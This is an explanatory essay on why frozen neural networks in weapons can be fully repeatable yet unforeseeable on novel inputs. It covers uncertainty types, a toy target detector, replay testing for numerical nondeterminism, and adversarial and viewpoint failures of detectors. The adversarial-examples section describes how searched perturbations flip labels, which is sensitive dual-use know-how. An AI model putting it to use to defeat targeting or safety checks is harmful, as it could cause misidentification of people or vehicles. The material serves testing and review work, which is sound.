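# Deterministic but unforeseeable behaviour of frozen neural networks in weapons

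## Chance and ignorance as two sources of unpredictability in a weapon

Some weapons use neural networks, programs that developers build from examples instead of writing out rules, to find targets in sensor data or to steer. Sooner or later one of these weapons does something nobody expected, such as marking a bus as a tank. Someone then has to judge whether this happened by chance, as when one shell in a salvo lands wide, or whether the weapon would have marked that bus as a tank every time, in which case testing it on the bus beforehand would have revealed the error.

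Chance and ignorance call for different tests. If an error happens by chance, testers can repeat the trial to estimate how often it occurs. If the weapon makes the same error every time, repeating the trial reveals nothing new, and testers would do better to try vehicles that nobody has tested. People don't blame a tester for failing to predict a chance event, but they may ask why testers missed an error they could have found.

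Official vocabulary does little to separate chance from ignorance. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which sets American policy on such weapons, lists malfunctions, coding errors, jamming and decoys alongside "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" in a single definition of "failure". This broad definition makes sense for a department that wants to avoid hitting the wrong people or objects whatever the cause, but it doesn't help distinguish one cause from another. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, found "significant ambiguity" even about what "predictable" means for a military AI system.

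### What freezing a network does

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and puts them through many rounds of arithmetic. In each round, the program multiplies the numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative totals with zero. The results become the input to the next round, and the results of the last round are the network's answer. Engineers call running a trained network in this way inference. A practical image classifier has millions of weights, but the example at the end of this section has only a few.

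The weights come from training. In the most common kind, supervised learning, developers collect examples together with the right answers, and an optimisation program adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to those answers. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the standard formula. For N examples xᵢ with right answers yᵢ, training looks for a function h that makes the average penalty small:

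(1/N) · Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the penalty for giving the output h(xᵢ) when the right answer was yᵢ. The sum covers only the training examples, so it doesn't measure what h does with any other input. Developers hope that good performance carries over to new inputs, and it usually does when those inputs resemble the training examples. But the method assumes that the training data represent the place where the system will work, and according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence RASAI Capability*, in defence "that assumption rarely holds".

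Training involves chance. The program typically starts from random weights and goes through the examples in shuffled order, so two training runs on the same data can produce networks that give different outputs for some inputs. This randomness ends when the developers freeze the network, meaning they stop changing its weights. The frozen weights are like a deck of cards that somebody shuffled and then sealed in a box. Chance determined the order of the cards, but that order is now fixed, and anyone who opens the box can read it.

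A frozen network does the same arithmetic on the same input, so it gives the same output unless the surrounding software adds a random step or the hardware behaves inconsistently. A tester can check for both. The weapon in the field is the same as the one that passed the test until somebody updates it, when the U.S. Department of Defense directive requires further testing.

Networks that keep learning in use differ from frozen ones, and aviation regulators already treat the two separately. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants different safety assurance methods for "learned" AI, which is static, and "learning" AI, which is dynamic. Developers can assure the safety of a learned system during design and validation, according to the FAA's roadmap as quoted by Urban Air Mobility News. A learning system may later adapt "in a manner that degrades performance", as quoted in Military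 & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. *Principles into Practice*, a military training tool developed with Britain's defence science laboratory, mentions online learning (learning during operation) as something a deployment might have to accommodate. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes weapons that learn while activated as carrying "an additional layer of uncertainty", because their behaviour may change without human input.

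The added unpredictability of a weapon that keeps learning need not involve chance either. Two copies with the same starting weights, update rule and sequence of experiences can end up with identical weights. But the same image may produce different outputs on Monday and Friday because the weights changed in between, and a reviewer who approved Monday's weights has not seen Friday's. Freezing the network removes this problem, but does not make its behaviour on untried inputs any easier to foresee.

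### Words for the system and words for what people know

A system is deterministic if the same input and internal state always produce the same output, and stochastic if they can produce different outputs, with frequencies that probability can describe. The US Department of Defense's modelling and simulation glossary (2011) likewise distinguishes a deterministic outcome, which "does not depend upon chance", from a stochastic one, which does. Its next entry defines a deterministic algorithm as a process with a "unique and predictable outcome" for a given set of inputs.

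A deterministic system produces a unique output for a given input, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone can work out the output in advance. A blog note, *Random thoughts on random topics*, gives the example of Garry Kasparov facing the chess computer Deep Thought. Even if the machine was strictly deterministic, the world champion could not say what it would play.

Describing what somebody knows about a system requires a second pair of terms. Aleatory uncertainty is attributed to chance, and more knowledge of the system would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing something that one could in principle find out. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may think both meanings equally likely, but a dictionary would settle the question, whereas no reference book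 could settle the coin toss. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) gives an example closer to engineering, a self-driving car whose mass the engineers know only to be between 950 and 1,050 kg. The mass does not vary from run to run, so weighing the car would remove the uncertainty.

As a rough guide for machine-learned systems, epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from ignorance, should be expected to be high for inputs far from the training data, according to *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022). These novel inputs differ in some relevant way from the ones used in training and testing.

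An outcome is unforeseeable when the people responsible could not have anticipated it with the knowledge and methods they had. This is a stronger claim than "unexpected", which means only that nobody anticipated it. Whether an outcome was unforeseeable depends on who was trying to anticipate it, with what methods, and when. Lawyers have their own tests for what someone ought to have foreseen, and a state must apply those tests in a weapons review, its legal assessment of a new weapon.

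Much of the confusion between chance and ignorance probably arises because many networks output numbers that look like probabilities. In *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) call machine learning "fundamentally stochastic" on the grounds that its models function as probability density functions and output the most likely prediction. That is defensible as a description of the mathematics behind the models, but it is misleading about what a frozen classifier does when it runs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate overconfident failure with an image classifier that labelled a picture "typewriter keyboard" with a certainty of 83.14%. If the classifier is run deterministically on the same picture again, it will produce the same label and the same percentage, because the calculation involves no random draw.

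### Four cases

Whether a system is stochastic and whether people can foresee what it does are separate questions, so all four combinations occur.

| Case | Example | Same input and state again | What people can say beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic and foreseeable | A timed fuse | Same result | When it will go off |
| Stochastic but well described | The scatter of shells | Usually a different result | How often each result will occur |
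| Deterministic and unforeseeable | A frozen classifier on novel inputs | Same result | Nothing reliable, until somebody runs that input |
| Stochastic and unforeseeable | A sampled language model in a new situation | Possibly a different result | Neither the result nor how often it will occur |

Real timed fuzes vary slightly in when they function, but for most purposes they can be treated as deterministic. According to *FM 6-40/MCWP 3-1.6.19* (1996), the US field manual on cannon gunnery, when a 155 mm howitzer fires one particular charge at 6,000 metres, 50% of time fuzes function within 0.11 second of the mean and 96% within 0.33 second.

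The shells from the same gun, with the same charge and identical settings, scatter much more visibly. Half land within 15 metres of the mean range line, 82% within 30 metres and 96% within 45. No gunner can say where the next round will fall, and yet any gunner with the firing tables can say how a hundred of them will. People have fought with this kind of unpredictability for a long time and know how to plan around it. (Some of the scatter comes from small variations that the manual calls "impractical to measure", which sounds a lot like ignorance, and *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* does treat the two labels as dependent on context.)

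A frozen classifier has no random scatter, but no firing table covers the inputs that nobody has tried. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists, among the dangers of AI-powered weapons, that they "may misclassify targets under unfamiliar conditions" and may escalate conflicts through "unpredictable outputs". Both can happen even when a network always gives the same answer to the same input.

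A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, usually has frozen weights as well. It deterministically computes a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, from the text so far. The software around it then commonly draws the next word at random according to those probabilities, which makes the whole system stochastic. Testers can learn how often each output occurs in a familiar situation by running the system many times, but in a new situation they do not know those frequencies, so they are ignorant of the chances themselves. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats this mixture of chance and ignorance as a separate type, in which sampling the system can reduce the ignorance but not the chance.

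### A target detector worked by hand

An invented detector, small enough to check with a pencil, shows how an error can be perfectly repeatable and still take people by surprise. It has two inputs: a vehicle's length l in metres, and its heat t on some arbitrary scale. Its arithmetic is

h1 = max(0, l − 4)

h2 = max(0, t − 0.5l)

score = h1 + 2·h2 − 3

The expression max(0, …) replaces a negative number with zero. So h1 is the length beyond four metres, and h2 is the heat beyond half a unit per metre of length. A positive score means "target". The numbers 4, 0.5, 2 and 3 are frozen.

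| Vehicle | l | t | h1 | h2 | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −3 | Not a target |
| Tank | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | Target |
| Long bus | 12 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 5 | Target |

Suppose the developers trained and tested the detector on cars and tanks like these, and it got every one right. Then a long bus appears, a kind of vehicle that nobody tested. The bus is cool for its size, so h2 is zero, but its length alone raises the score to 5, which is higher than the tank's. Running the same bus through the detector again gives 5 again, because the calculation involves no chance.

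Somebody who knows every weight can predict every result of the detector as built. That would no longer be true if the software added a random number between −10 and 10, with all values equally likely, to the score before checking its sign. The same bus would then be classified as a target three times in four, at random.

No one could have seen the problem from the clean test report, because a different detector, with score = 3·h2 − 3, would have produced the same report. This detector correctly gives the car −3 and the tank 1.5, and it also correctly gives the bus −3. The frozen weights already determined which of the two detectors the developers had, but the two are indistinguishable on the vehicles tested, so the tests could not reveal it.

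The bus error could have been foreseen in this toy example. A few lines of algebra show that a vehicle with h2 at zero scores l − 7, so the detector marks anything longer than seven metres as a target, however cold. A careful tester would have found this quickly. In a network with millions of weights, nobody can work out the answer this way, and testing every input is not feasible either. The number of possible grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has about 24,000 digits. Anyone with an exact copy of the network can easily predict its output for a single image by running that image through the copy, but people don't know which inputs the weapon will meet and so which ones they should test.

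Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the first death of a driver in a self-driving car, which came after 130 million miles of testing. Other researchers attributed the accident to extremely rare circumstances and cited it as a reason to take epistemic uncertainty seriously.

Chance can still enter from outside the network, through the sensor. A parked, cool truck exactly seven metres long has a score of exactly zero, so it is not a target. If the sensor reads 7.1 metres on one pass, the score is 0.1 and the truck is classified as a target. If it reads 6.9 metres on the next, the truck is again classified as not a target. An observer who sees only the outputs will report that the weapon's classification of a parked truck keeps changing, and may well attribute this to the network, although the network always gives the same output for the same measurement.

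## Testing whether the same input gives the same output

When a weapon's classification of a parked truck keeps changing, the cause may be the network or the data it receives. Testers can find out which by running a replay test. They record the network's input, feed exactly the same input back in many times, and compare the outputs. If the outputs never differ, the network is repeatable and the variation came from the data.

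*Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) calls inference deterministic if one platform always gives the same output for the same model and input, and consistent if all platforms agree with each other. Drones in the same delivery can each repeat their own outputs exactly, yet disagree with one another if their chips differ, so a tester who tries one drone before approving a thousand needs to know about both properties.

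### Running the replay test

The tester first draws a boundary around the system and records everything that enters it as input. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a server that runs a language model for many users. The server is deterministic, because it gives the same results whenever it receives the same full set of requests. But a user who sends the same question twice may get two different answers, because the other requests, which the user cannot see, may have changed. For a weapon, it makes sense to draw two boundaries, one around the network alone and one around the whole chain from sensor data to final decision.

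Testers should then save the numbers that entered the network, after any cropping and rescaling. A compressed video of the scene is not enough, because compression alters the pixels. They also need the system's internal state at the start: any data kept from earlier frames, the clock reading, and the seed of any random number generator. To check whether two copies of a file are identical to the last bit, testers can compare their hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the files. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, checked their test images this way on every circuit board before comparing any outputs.

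Some inputs are easy to miss. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that the standard template for one language model inserted the current date into every prompt. When their runs went past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts appeared to give different text on different hardware, although they would otherwise have matched. These false differences disappeared when the researchers kept the date constant.

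The third step is to keep the software and hardware the same. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) lists what to hold fixed when inspectors check a rival state's claims about its AI computing, and the list also suits a weapon. It covers the chip model, the exact weights in the format deployed, all software versions, the way the work is split across chips, and the batch size, meaning how many inputs the chip processes together. Testers should record what actually ran, because it may differ from what they requested. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra requested a particular calculation library and got no error message, but later found in the logs that the software had used a generic one, so they had been comparing a configuration with itself.

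The tester then reruns the recording in more than one session. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) offers a good pattern. The same calculations ran up to 200 times on an M1 chip, then again after recompiling the program, in a fresh process, and with the same input in each of sixteen positions in a batch. The results were identical, bit for bit, in every test.

How many reruns are enough depends on how rare a variation the tester wants to catch. If the output changes in a fraction p of runs, then k independent reruns will reveal this with probability

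1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a change occurs in one run out of a hundred on average, 200 independent reruns give an 87% chance of seeing it and 300 give 95%. Reruns without a restart may not be independent, because some software makes a variable choice when it starts and then keeps to it. A thousand such reruns may be no more informative than one.

Finally, the tester compares raw scores as well as final decisions. In a slide presentation, Schlögl and colleagues showed a borderline picture of clothing that an Intel chip labelled "Shirt" with a score of 0.50000011 and an AMD chip labelled "Coat" with a score of 0.49999996. On an easier picture, both chips chose "Shirt", with scores of 0.98742348 and 0.98742346, so comparing only the labels would have missed the difference. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) explains that, for medical images, a numerical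 difference is harmless when the leading answer is far ahead and becomes visible when it changes which answer leads.

### Why the same scene is not the same input

The numbers that reach the network are almost never the same twice, even when soldiers would call a trial a repeat because it has the same truck, road and drone. Sensor noise varies, automatic exposure adjusts to a passing cloud, and a frame taken a few milliseconds later shows the truck from a slightly different place. If the processor is busy or hot and falls behind, the software may skip a frame, so the next stage receives a different sequence. Most of these small changes don't affect the label the network assigns, but some can.

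A tracker adds memory by linking detections across frames, so that it treats a vehicle seen in several frames as the same vehicle. Its output for the present frame therefore depends on earlier frames. Suppose a simple tracker averages the detector's current score with its own previous score and reports a target when the result is positive. If the detector's current score is 1 and the tracker's previous score was −3, the new score is −1 and the tracker reports no target. If its previous score was 3, the new score is 2 and it reports a target. The image and the arithmetic are the same in both runs, but the outputs differ because the tracker started from different internal states.

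A sensible trial therefore has two parts. Testers might first record twenty passes over the same truck, with the weapon marking it as a target on fourteen of them. They then replay each recording repeatedly from its own saved starting state. If every replay reproduces the original result, the network and tracker contribute no randomness, and the results differed between passes because the sensor data varied that day. The weapon as a whole may still be stochastic from its operator's point of view, since nobody controls the noise in the camera.

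### Randomness that developers put there

In a language model, the temperature setting controls how strongly the random choice of each next token (a word or piece of a word) favours likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely one. Variation from random sampling is easy to find, because the temperature is set in the configuration and the variation shows up after a few reruns.

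A fixed seed can hide randomness in the system. Computers normally produce "random" numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. A developer who fixes the seed for testing will get perfect repeatability, but the fielded version will lose it if it picks a new seed at each start. Testers should run the replay with the seed handled exactly as in the field, and then with several different seeds.

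Dropout is a less obvious reason why the same input can give different outputs. During training, many networks randomly switch off some of their internal units on every pass, which makes them rely less on any single unit. Developers normally turn dropout off for use, but a programmer can forget to. Some developers leave it on deliberately, because the spread of answers over repeated passes gives a rough indication of how uncertain the result is. Either way, the raw scores vary when testers replay one image within a single session, even if the label stays the same. If dropout was left on by accident, one line of code that puts the network into evaluation mode fixes the problem. If it was left on deliberately, the tester should treat the network as stochastic and find out how the software combines the passes.

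### Sums that depend on their order

The remaining sources of variation are harder to see, and they all come from rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so they round after each addition, and the total can depend on the order in which they add. Schlögl and colleagues show this with a toy computer that keeps one significant digit, apart from storing whole numbers up to ten exactly. It has to add 7, 4 and −5:

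(7 + 4) − 5 = 10 − 5 = 5, because 11 rounds to 10

7 + (4 − 5) = 7 − 1 = 6

If a detector marked everything above 5.5 as a target, the order of addition would determine the result. Real computers keep more digits and the differences are usually tiny, but a network performs millions of these additions. Thinking Machines Lab shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000 times, added them in each order, and got 102 different totals.

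This doesn't mean that neural networks on parallel chips must be random, though people often conclude that it does. A program that always adds in the same order always makes the same rounding errors. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) and got the same result every time. Cankaya wrote an emulator that ran on ordinary processors and reproduced, bit for bit, the rounding of a language model's calculations on four types of GPU, so those rounding errors weren't random. Outputs can vary between runs only if something changes the order of addition.

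A race condition can make a frozen network give different outputs for the same input. Hundreds of processor cores each compute part of a sum, and if each core adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition can change from run to run. This variation is random, but it is rare when running finished networks. Cankaya tested models from several developers and found it only in certain routines that unpack compressed weights. Qwen 3 8B's output varied between runs with one such routine but repeated exactly with another. Testers find a race by replaying one input many times under a heavy processing load, and they remove it by switching to a routine that combines the parts in a fixed order.

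Batch size is a more common cause on shared servers. A chip may split up its sums differently when it handles one request than when it handles thirty, so the answer to one request depends very slightly on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen language model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". All 1,000 were identical throughout when the lab used routines that add in the same order at every batch size. These routines were slower. A separate timing test took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 with the faster of two repeatable versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers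 of a widely used server program adopted the same approach.

A weapon's onboard computer may process one frame at a time, which keeps the batch size constant. But if the software cuts out every candidate object in an image and classifies the cut-outs together, the batch grows with the number of objects in view. The score for one vehicle could then shift slightly when another enters the image. Testers can check for this by running the same cut-out through the network by itself and in a batch with others.

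An ordinary replay test can miss variation caused by auto-tuning. A GPU has several methods for the same calculation, and some software times them at start-up and keeps the fastest. The timings vary with whatever else the machine is doing. Schlögl and colleagues started a fresh session 33 times on one GPU, using the same image classifier and picture, and saw six different sequences of methods, which led to four different sets of scores. Cooper and colleagues repeated an identical tuning search on one device, and it picked a different option as fastest for one of nine sizes of calculation. A tester has to restart the software between replays to detect this variation. The remedy is to choose the methods once, save the choice, and install it on every unit.

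Different chips and compilers also add numbers in different orders. Schlögl and colleagues ran fixed image classifiers on 75 platforms and got up to 26 different sets of final scores. Outputs did not vary between runs on any of the 64 platforms with ordinary processors. On the 11 GPU platforms, 39 of 99 outputs varied between runs, but this variation disappeared when the researchers controlled for the causes they had identified, such as auto-tuning. Labels rarely changed on natural images. The study used a 2021 version of TensorFlow, so its exact figures are now mostly of historical interest, but its design is still a useful model.

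Language models are more exposed, because each token they produce becomes part of the input for the next, so one changed token can change the rest of the text. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of four models at temperature zero in twelve settings, combining two GPU types, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. For one model, more than 90% of answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point when the arithmetic used a coarse 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% with 32 bits. On another test, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the settings, which is slightly less than three of the test's 30 questions.

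Cooper and colleagues found that each tenfold gain in numerical precision made flipped tokens about ten times rarer, but they found no level at which the flips stopped. They instead fixed the order of addition for the calculations that make up most of a language model's computation, and these then gave identical bits on three types of GPU. In one test, one token out of 381,426 still flipped, and they traced it to a step whose order they hadn't fixed.

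### Small computers of the kind a drone can carry

Most of these findings come from data centres. A drone is more likely to carry a small board, and recent work on such boards is more reassuring. Much of it concerns networks that developers have compressed to 8-bit whole numbers (INT8) to make them faster. A chip can add whole numbers without rounding, so the order in which it adds them doesn't change the total, as long as the total fits in the space available.

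*CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) describes a camera system that finds and measures cucumbers, tested on a laptop, a Raspberry Pi and an Nvidia Jetson (a small board with a GPU). The system is a stand-in for drone hardware and not evidence about any weapon, but it shows the effect each configuration change can have.

| What changed | Effect on raw output | Effect on decisions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
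| Chip (four Raspberry Pi boards), 32-bit, same library | None | None | Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra |
| Calculation library on one chip, 32-bit | Different on all 1,000 images | No label changed | Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra |
| Chip or library, INT8 | None | None | Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra |
| Laptop to Jetson, 32-bit | Detection boxes identical | None | *CucumberVision at the Edge* |
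| 32-bit to 16-bit on the Jetson | Boxes moved 0.69 pixel on average | Every cucumber still found | *CucumberVision at the Edge* |
| 32-bit to INT8 throughout, on the Raspberry Pi | Confidence scores rounded to zero | No cucumber found | *CucumberVision at the Edge* |

The compressed detector in the last row would pass a replay test even though it returned nothing for any image. It had to store box positions, which run up to 640, and confidence scores, which run up to 1, on one shared scale with steps of 7.71. A confidence of 0.85 is about a tenth of a step, so it became zero.

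Compression can also change answers less dramatically. When Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra compressed two standard image classifiers to INT8, the top label changed on 8.0% and 6.8% of 500 images, and the changes were identical on both chips they tried. The compressed network is therefore a different frozen network and needs its own accuracy tests. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) describes such testing for another fruit detector, whose developers built the final program on the board that would run it and then measured accuracy again.

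Using whole numbers doesn't fully guarantee the same output either. According to Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, some older Intel-type processors can't store an intermediate sum above 32,767. Ordinary products such as 200 × 90 and 210 × 90 add up to 36,900, which the chip reduces to that limit. Different versions of the program pair different products, so their results can differ. The chips in the Raspberry Pi boards don't have this step.

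Developers can design a system from the start to give the same output on different chips. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) presents a system that does the whole calculation in whole numbers and gives the same bits on different hardware, even for a large language model. *From Compression to Deployment* (2026) reports that a small network made identical predictions on two very different microcontrollers because its developers did the rounding in their own software. For aircraft, *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) describes how to generate code from a network in a form meant for safety certification, and analyses the longest time the code can take to run. Limiting the running time also helps with replay, because a calculation that always finishes on time never forces the software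 to skip a frame.

### What to expect from each kind of model

An image detector with frozen weights should give exactly the same output each time an input is replayed on an ordinary processor or an INT8 board. If the output varies on a GPU, the tester should first rule out auto-tuning and then the clean-up step after the network. Detectors typically propose several overlapping boxes for one object, and this step deletes the duplicates. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) describes a detector whose raw outputs were nearly identical across processors but whose final boxes differed, because the clean-up step received boxes with nearly tied scores in an unstable order. Sorting the boxes by score and then by position fixed the problem. If the output still varies, something random is probably switched on, and the tester should check for dropout.

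To test a tracker, testers have to record the whole sequence of frames, their time stamps and the contents of the tracker's memory at the start. When they replay all of these, the tracker should give exactly the same output, provided that the software processes the frames in a fixed order. If the output repeats when testers feed in frames one by one but varies at full speed, the tracker probably has a timing problem, such as skipped frames or two parts of the program running in an order that varies.

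A learned controller, which turns sensor readings into steering commands, is often a small network that is easy to test by replaying recorded readings. Some controllers add random noise to their actions during training, and testers should check that the deployed version doesn't. A replay tests only the network's responses to recorded readings. In flight, each command changes the next reading, so even a rounding difference between two chips can grow.

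A language model that samples its words will fail the test by design. At temperature zero, it may pass on a dedicated machine with a fixed batch size and fail on a shared server. Testers can make its output exactly repeatable by giving up some speed, so a supplier who says that variation is unavoidable should explain what still causes it.

A reviewer cannot answer these questions from the name of a fielded product. Ukrainian drones, for example, may carry terminal-guidance modules, small computers that keep the drone aimed at its target over the last stretch, when jamming may have cut the pilot's radio link. Such a module might use a neural detector, a simpler program that matches patches of image from frame to frame, or both, and the recordings needed for a test depend on which it uses. The reviewer also needs to know the board and chip, the number format of the weights, whether the software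 tunes itself at start-up, and what data the tracker has stored when the pilot hands over control. Two modules sold under the same name could differ in any of these ways after a change of supplier.

For a language model that supports targeting, for example by summarising intelligence reports, the reviewer should ask what the temperature is, how seeds are handled, and whether other users share the server. The reviewer should also ask for the full prompt, including any date or search results the software inserts, because an analyst who types the same question on two days may be sending the model two different inputs. If the operator saves only the question and the answer, nobody can later replay the run that led to a strike.

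## Finding inputs on which a repeatable targeting model gives unexpected answers

A targeting model can pass the replay test and still give the same wrong answer every time, as the hand-worked detector did with long buses. Once testers have ruled out randomness, their job is to choose new inputs and run each one once.

### Why having the weights is not enough

Testers with a copy of a frozen network can run any image through it, but they usually can't predict what it will do by looking at its weights. To find out what it will do with tanks under snow, for instance, they have to get pictures of tanks under snow and run them.

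Training fits the weights only to the examples, but the network gives an output for every possible image, including static from a broken camera, because its arithmetic works on any numbers. For an image that was not among the examples, even one similar to them, the output is whatever the weights happen to produce.

Working out what they imply means keeping track of which units the max(0, …) rule sets to zero. For a fixed pattern of zeros, the rest of the calculation is only multiplication and addition. The hand-worked detector has two units that apply the rule, so it has at most four patterns, and a little algebra on one of them was enough to find the bus error. A network with a thousand such units could have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, a number with 302 digits. Many of these never occur, but there are still too many that do for anyone to check one by one.

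Each input can be pictured as a point. For the hand-worked detector, each vehicle is a point on a sheet of paper, with length along one edge and heat along the other, and a bent line called the decision boundary separates targets from everything else. A colour image 224 pixels square, a common input size for classifiers, consists of 150,528 numbers, so it is a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. The decision boundary in that space is a surface that nobody can draw. A photograph of a tank may be far from this surface in nearly every direction and very close to it in a few.

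A simple sum shows how that can happen. Suppose a model multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results to get a score. Now change every number by 0.004, about one step of brightness out of 256. If the changes are randomly up or down, they mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.016. If every change pushes the score upwards, it moves by 6. A person would notice neither change, and a tester who adds random noise to images will practically never produce the second kind. Deep networks are much more complicated than this sum, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness.

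### Small changes, shifts and odd angles

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) made this weakness famous. The researchers took images that a network classified correctly and used an optimisation program to search for a very small change that would alter the label. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. The altered images are called adversarial examples. With handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

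Szegedy and colleagues described the errors as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds. Networks that the researchers had trained separately on different data also misclassified many of the altered images, so the errors were not just an accident of one training run. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reported single faint patterns that could each change the label of most natural images when added to them.

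All of these changes came from a deliberate search, so they may not show what would happen without one. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested small changes without searching for ones that would alter the label. They took 1,000 images and six networks and moved or resized each picture by one pixel. The label changed up to 30% of the time. For five of the networks, a one-pixel shift changed 11% to 29% of labels when the picture was small and surrounded by black, and 5% to 14% when it was an ordinary crop.

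The cause they found is that these networks discard some values from their internal grids to save computation, for example by keeping every second one. A unit that responds only when a wheel is exactly in the centre of its view may then respond when the wheel falls on an even-numbered pixel but not when it falls on an odd one. An engineer could have predicted that shifting an image would cause some errors, but not which images would be affected.

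An image classifier can misidentify familiar objects shown at unfamiliar angles. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used computer graphics to render 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a fire truck, and tested Inception-v3, a standard classifier of the time, on the images. It classified 83% correctly from common viewpoints, slightly more than on real photographs, so the rendering did not explain the errors that followed. When the objects were placed in random positions, the median accuracy per object was only 3.09%. The wrong labels were also hard to predict, because across the 30 objects they included 990 of the 1,000 available.

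The 3% figure makes the classifier look worse than it is, because the random positions include buses a long way off and buses upside down, and real buses are rarely upside down. It is more worrying that, from a position the classifier got right, a turn of eight to ten degrees was typically enough to find a wrong answer. A parked truck seen from a drone passing 100 metres away at 15 metres per second appears to turn by nearly nine degrees in one second.

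### Newer models and military imagery

Networks have improved since then. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) repeated the one-pixel test on old and new designs. ResNet50, an older network, changed its label after 5.5% of random shifts, while two newer ones, ConvNext-L and DINOv2, changed theirs after 2.1% and 2.4%. However, for about 40% of images, some one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's internal description of the image enough that a different picture became its closest match in a set of 1,300. Developers often build specialised detectors on top of such general-purpose descriptions, so stable labels on everyday photographs may not mean stable labels in a military task. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) likewise identifies viewpoints from which a small camera movement greatly changes these descriptions.

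At least some models have become better at recognizing objects from odd angles. Ollikka, Abbas and Perin (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, found that people beat a range of vision networks and large vision-language models, except for Google's Gemini 1.5, which performed very well. That model is now several generations old, so it isn't safe to assume that a vehicle on its side defeats every current system. The same reasoning doesn't extend to a small detector on a drone, which has far less computing power.

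The most useful recent evidence on military imagery comes from a European consortium of research institutes and arms companies. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of public detectors on 3,316 frames from 80 videos filmed in France and in snowy Norway. The videos showed people, cars, tanks and other military vehicles, some half hidden by trees. The consortium had never released the footage, so no public detector could have been trained on it.

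The score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100% and rises when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. The best detector reached 29.3%. On a stricter version of the score, no detector got above 10% for small objects filmed from the air, though some passed 60% for people who appeared large and close. Part of the shortfall is an artefact of the labelling, because the official outline of a tank included its gun barrel, and a detector trained on civilian vehicles could find the tank but score lower for leaving out the barrel.

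None of these detectors had been trained on military images, so the scores don't measure how a fielded weapon would perform, but they do show how current detectors respond to novel inputs. They also suggest that retraining is not a simple repair. After Liezenga and colleagues gave the detectors extra training on civilian drone footage, a medium-sized version of the best family improved from 17.5% to 27.1% on the aerial videos but fell from 26.9% to 18.9% on the ones filmed from the ground. They conclude that training on military images remains crucial.

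Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) report in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* that vehicle detectors also lose accuracy on civilian aerial images when the place, light, resolution or camera angle changes. Training on generated images that resembled the new place raised average precision by 4% to 23%. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) reports that newer designs handle vehicles at many orientations better than older ones did, but still lists height, viewing angle and weather among the main difficulties.

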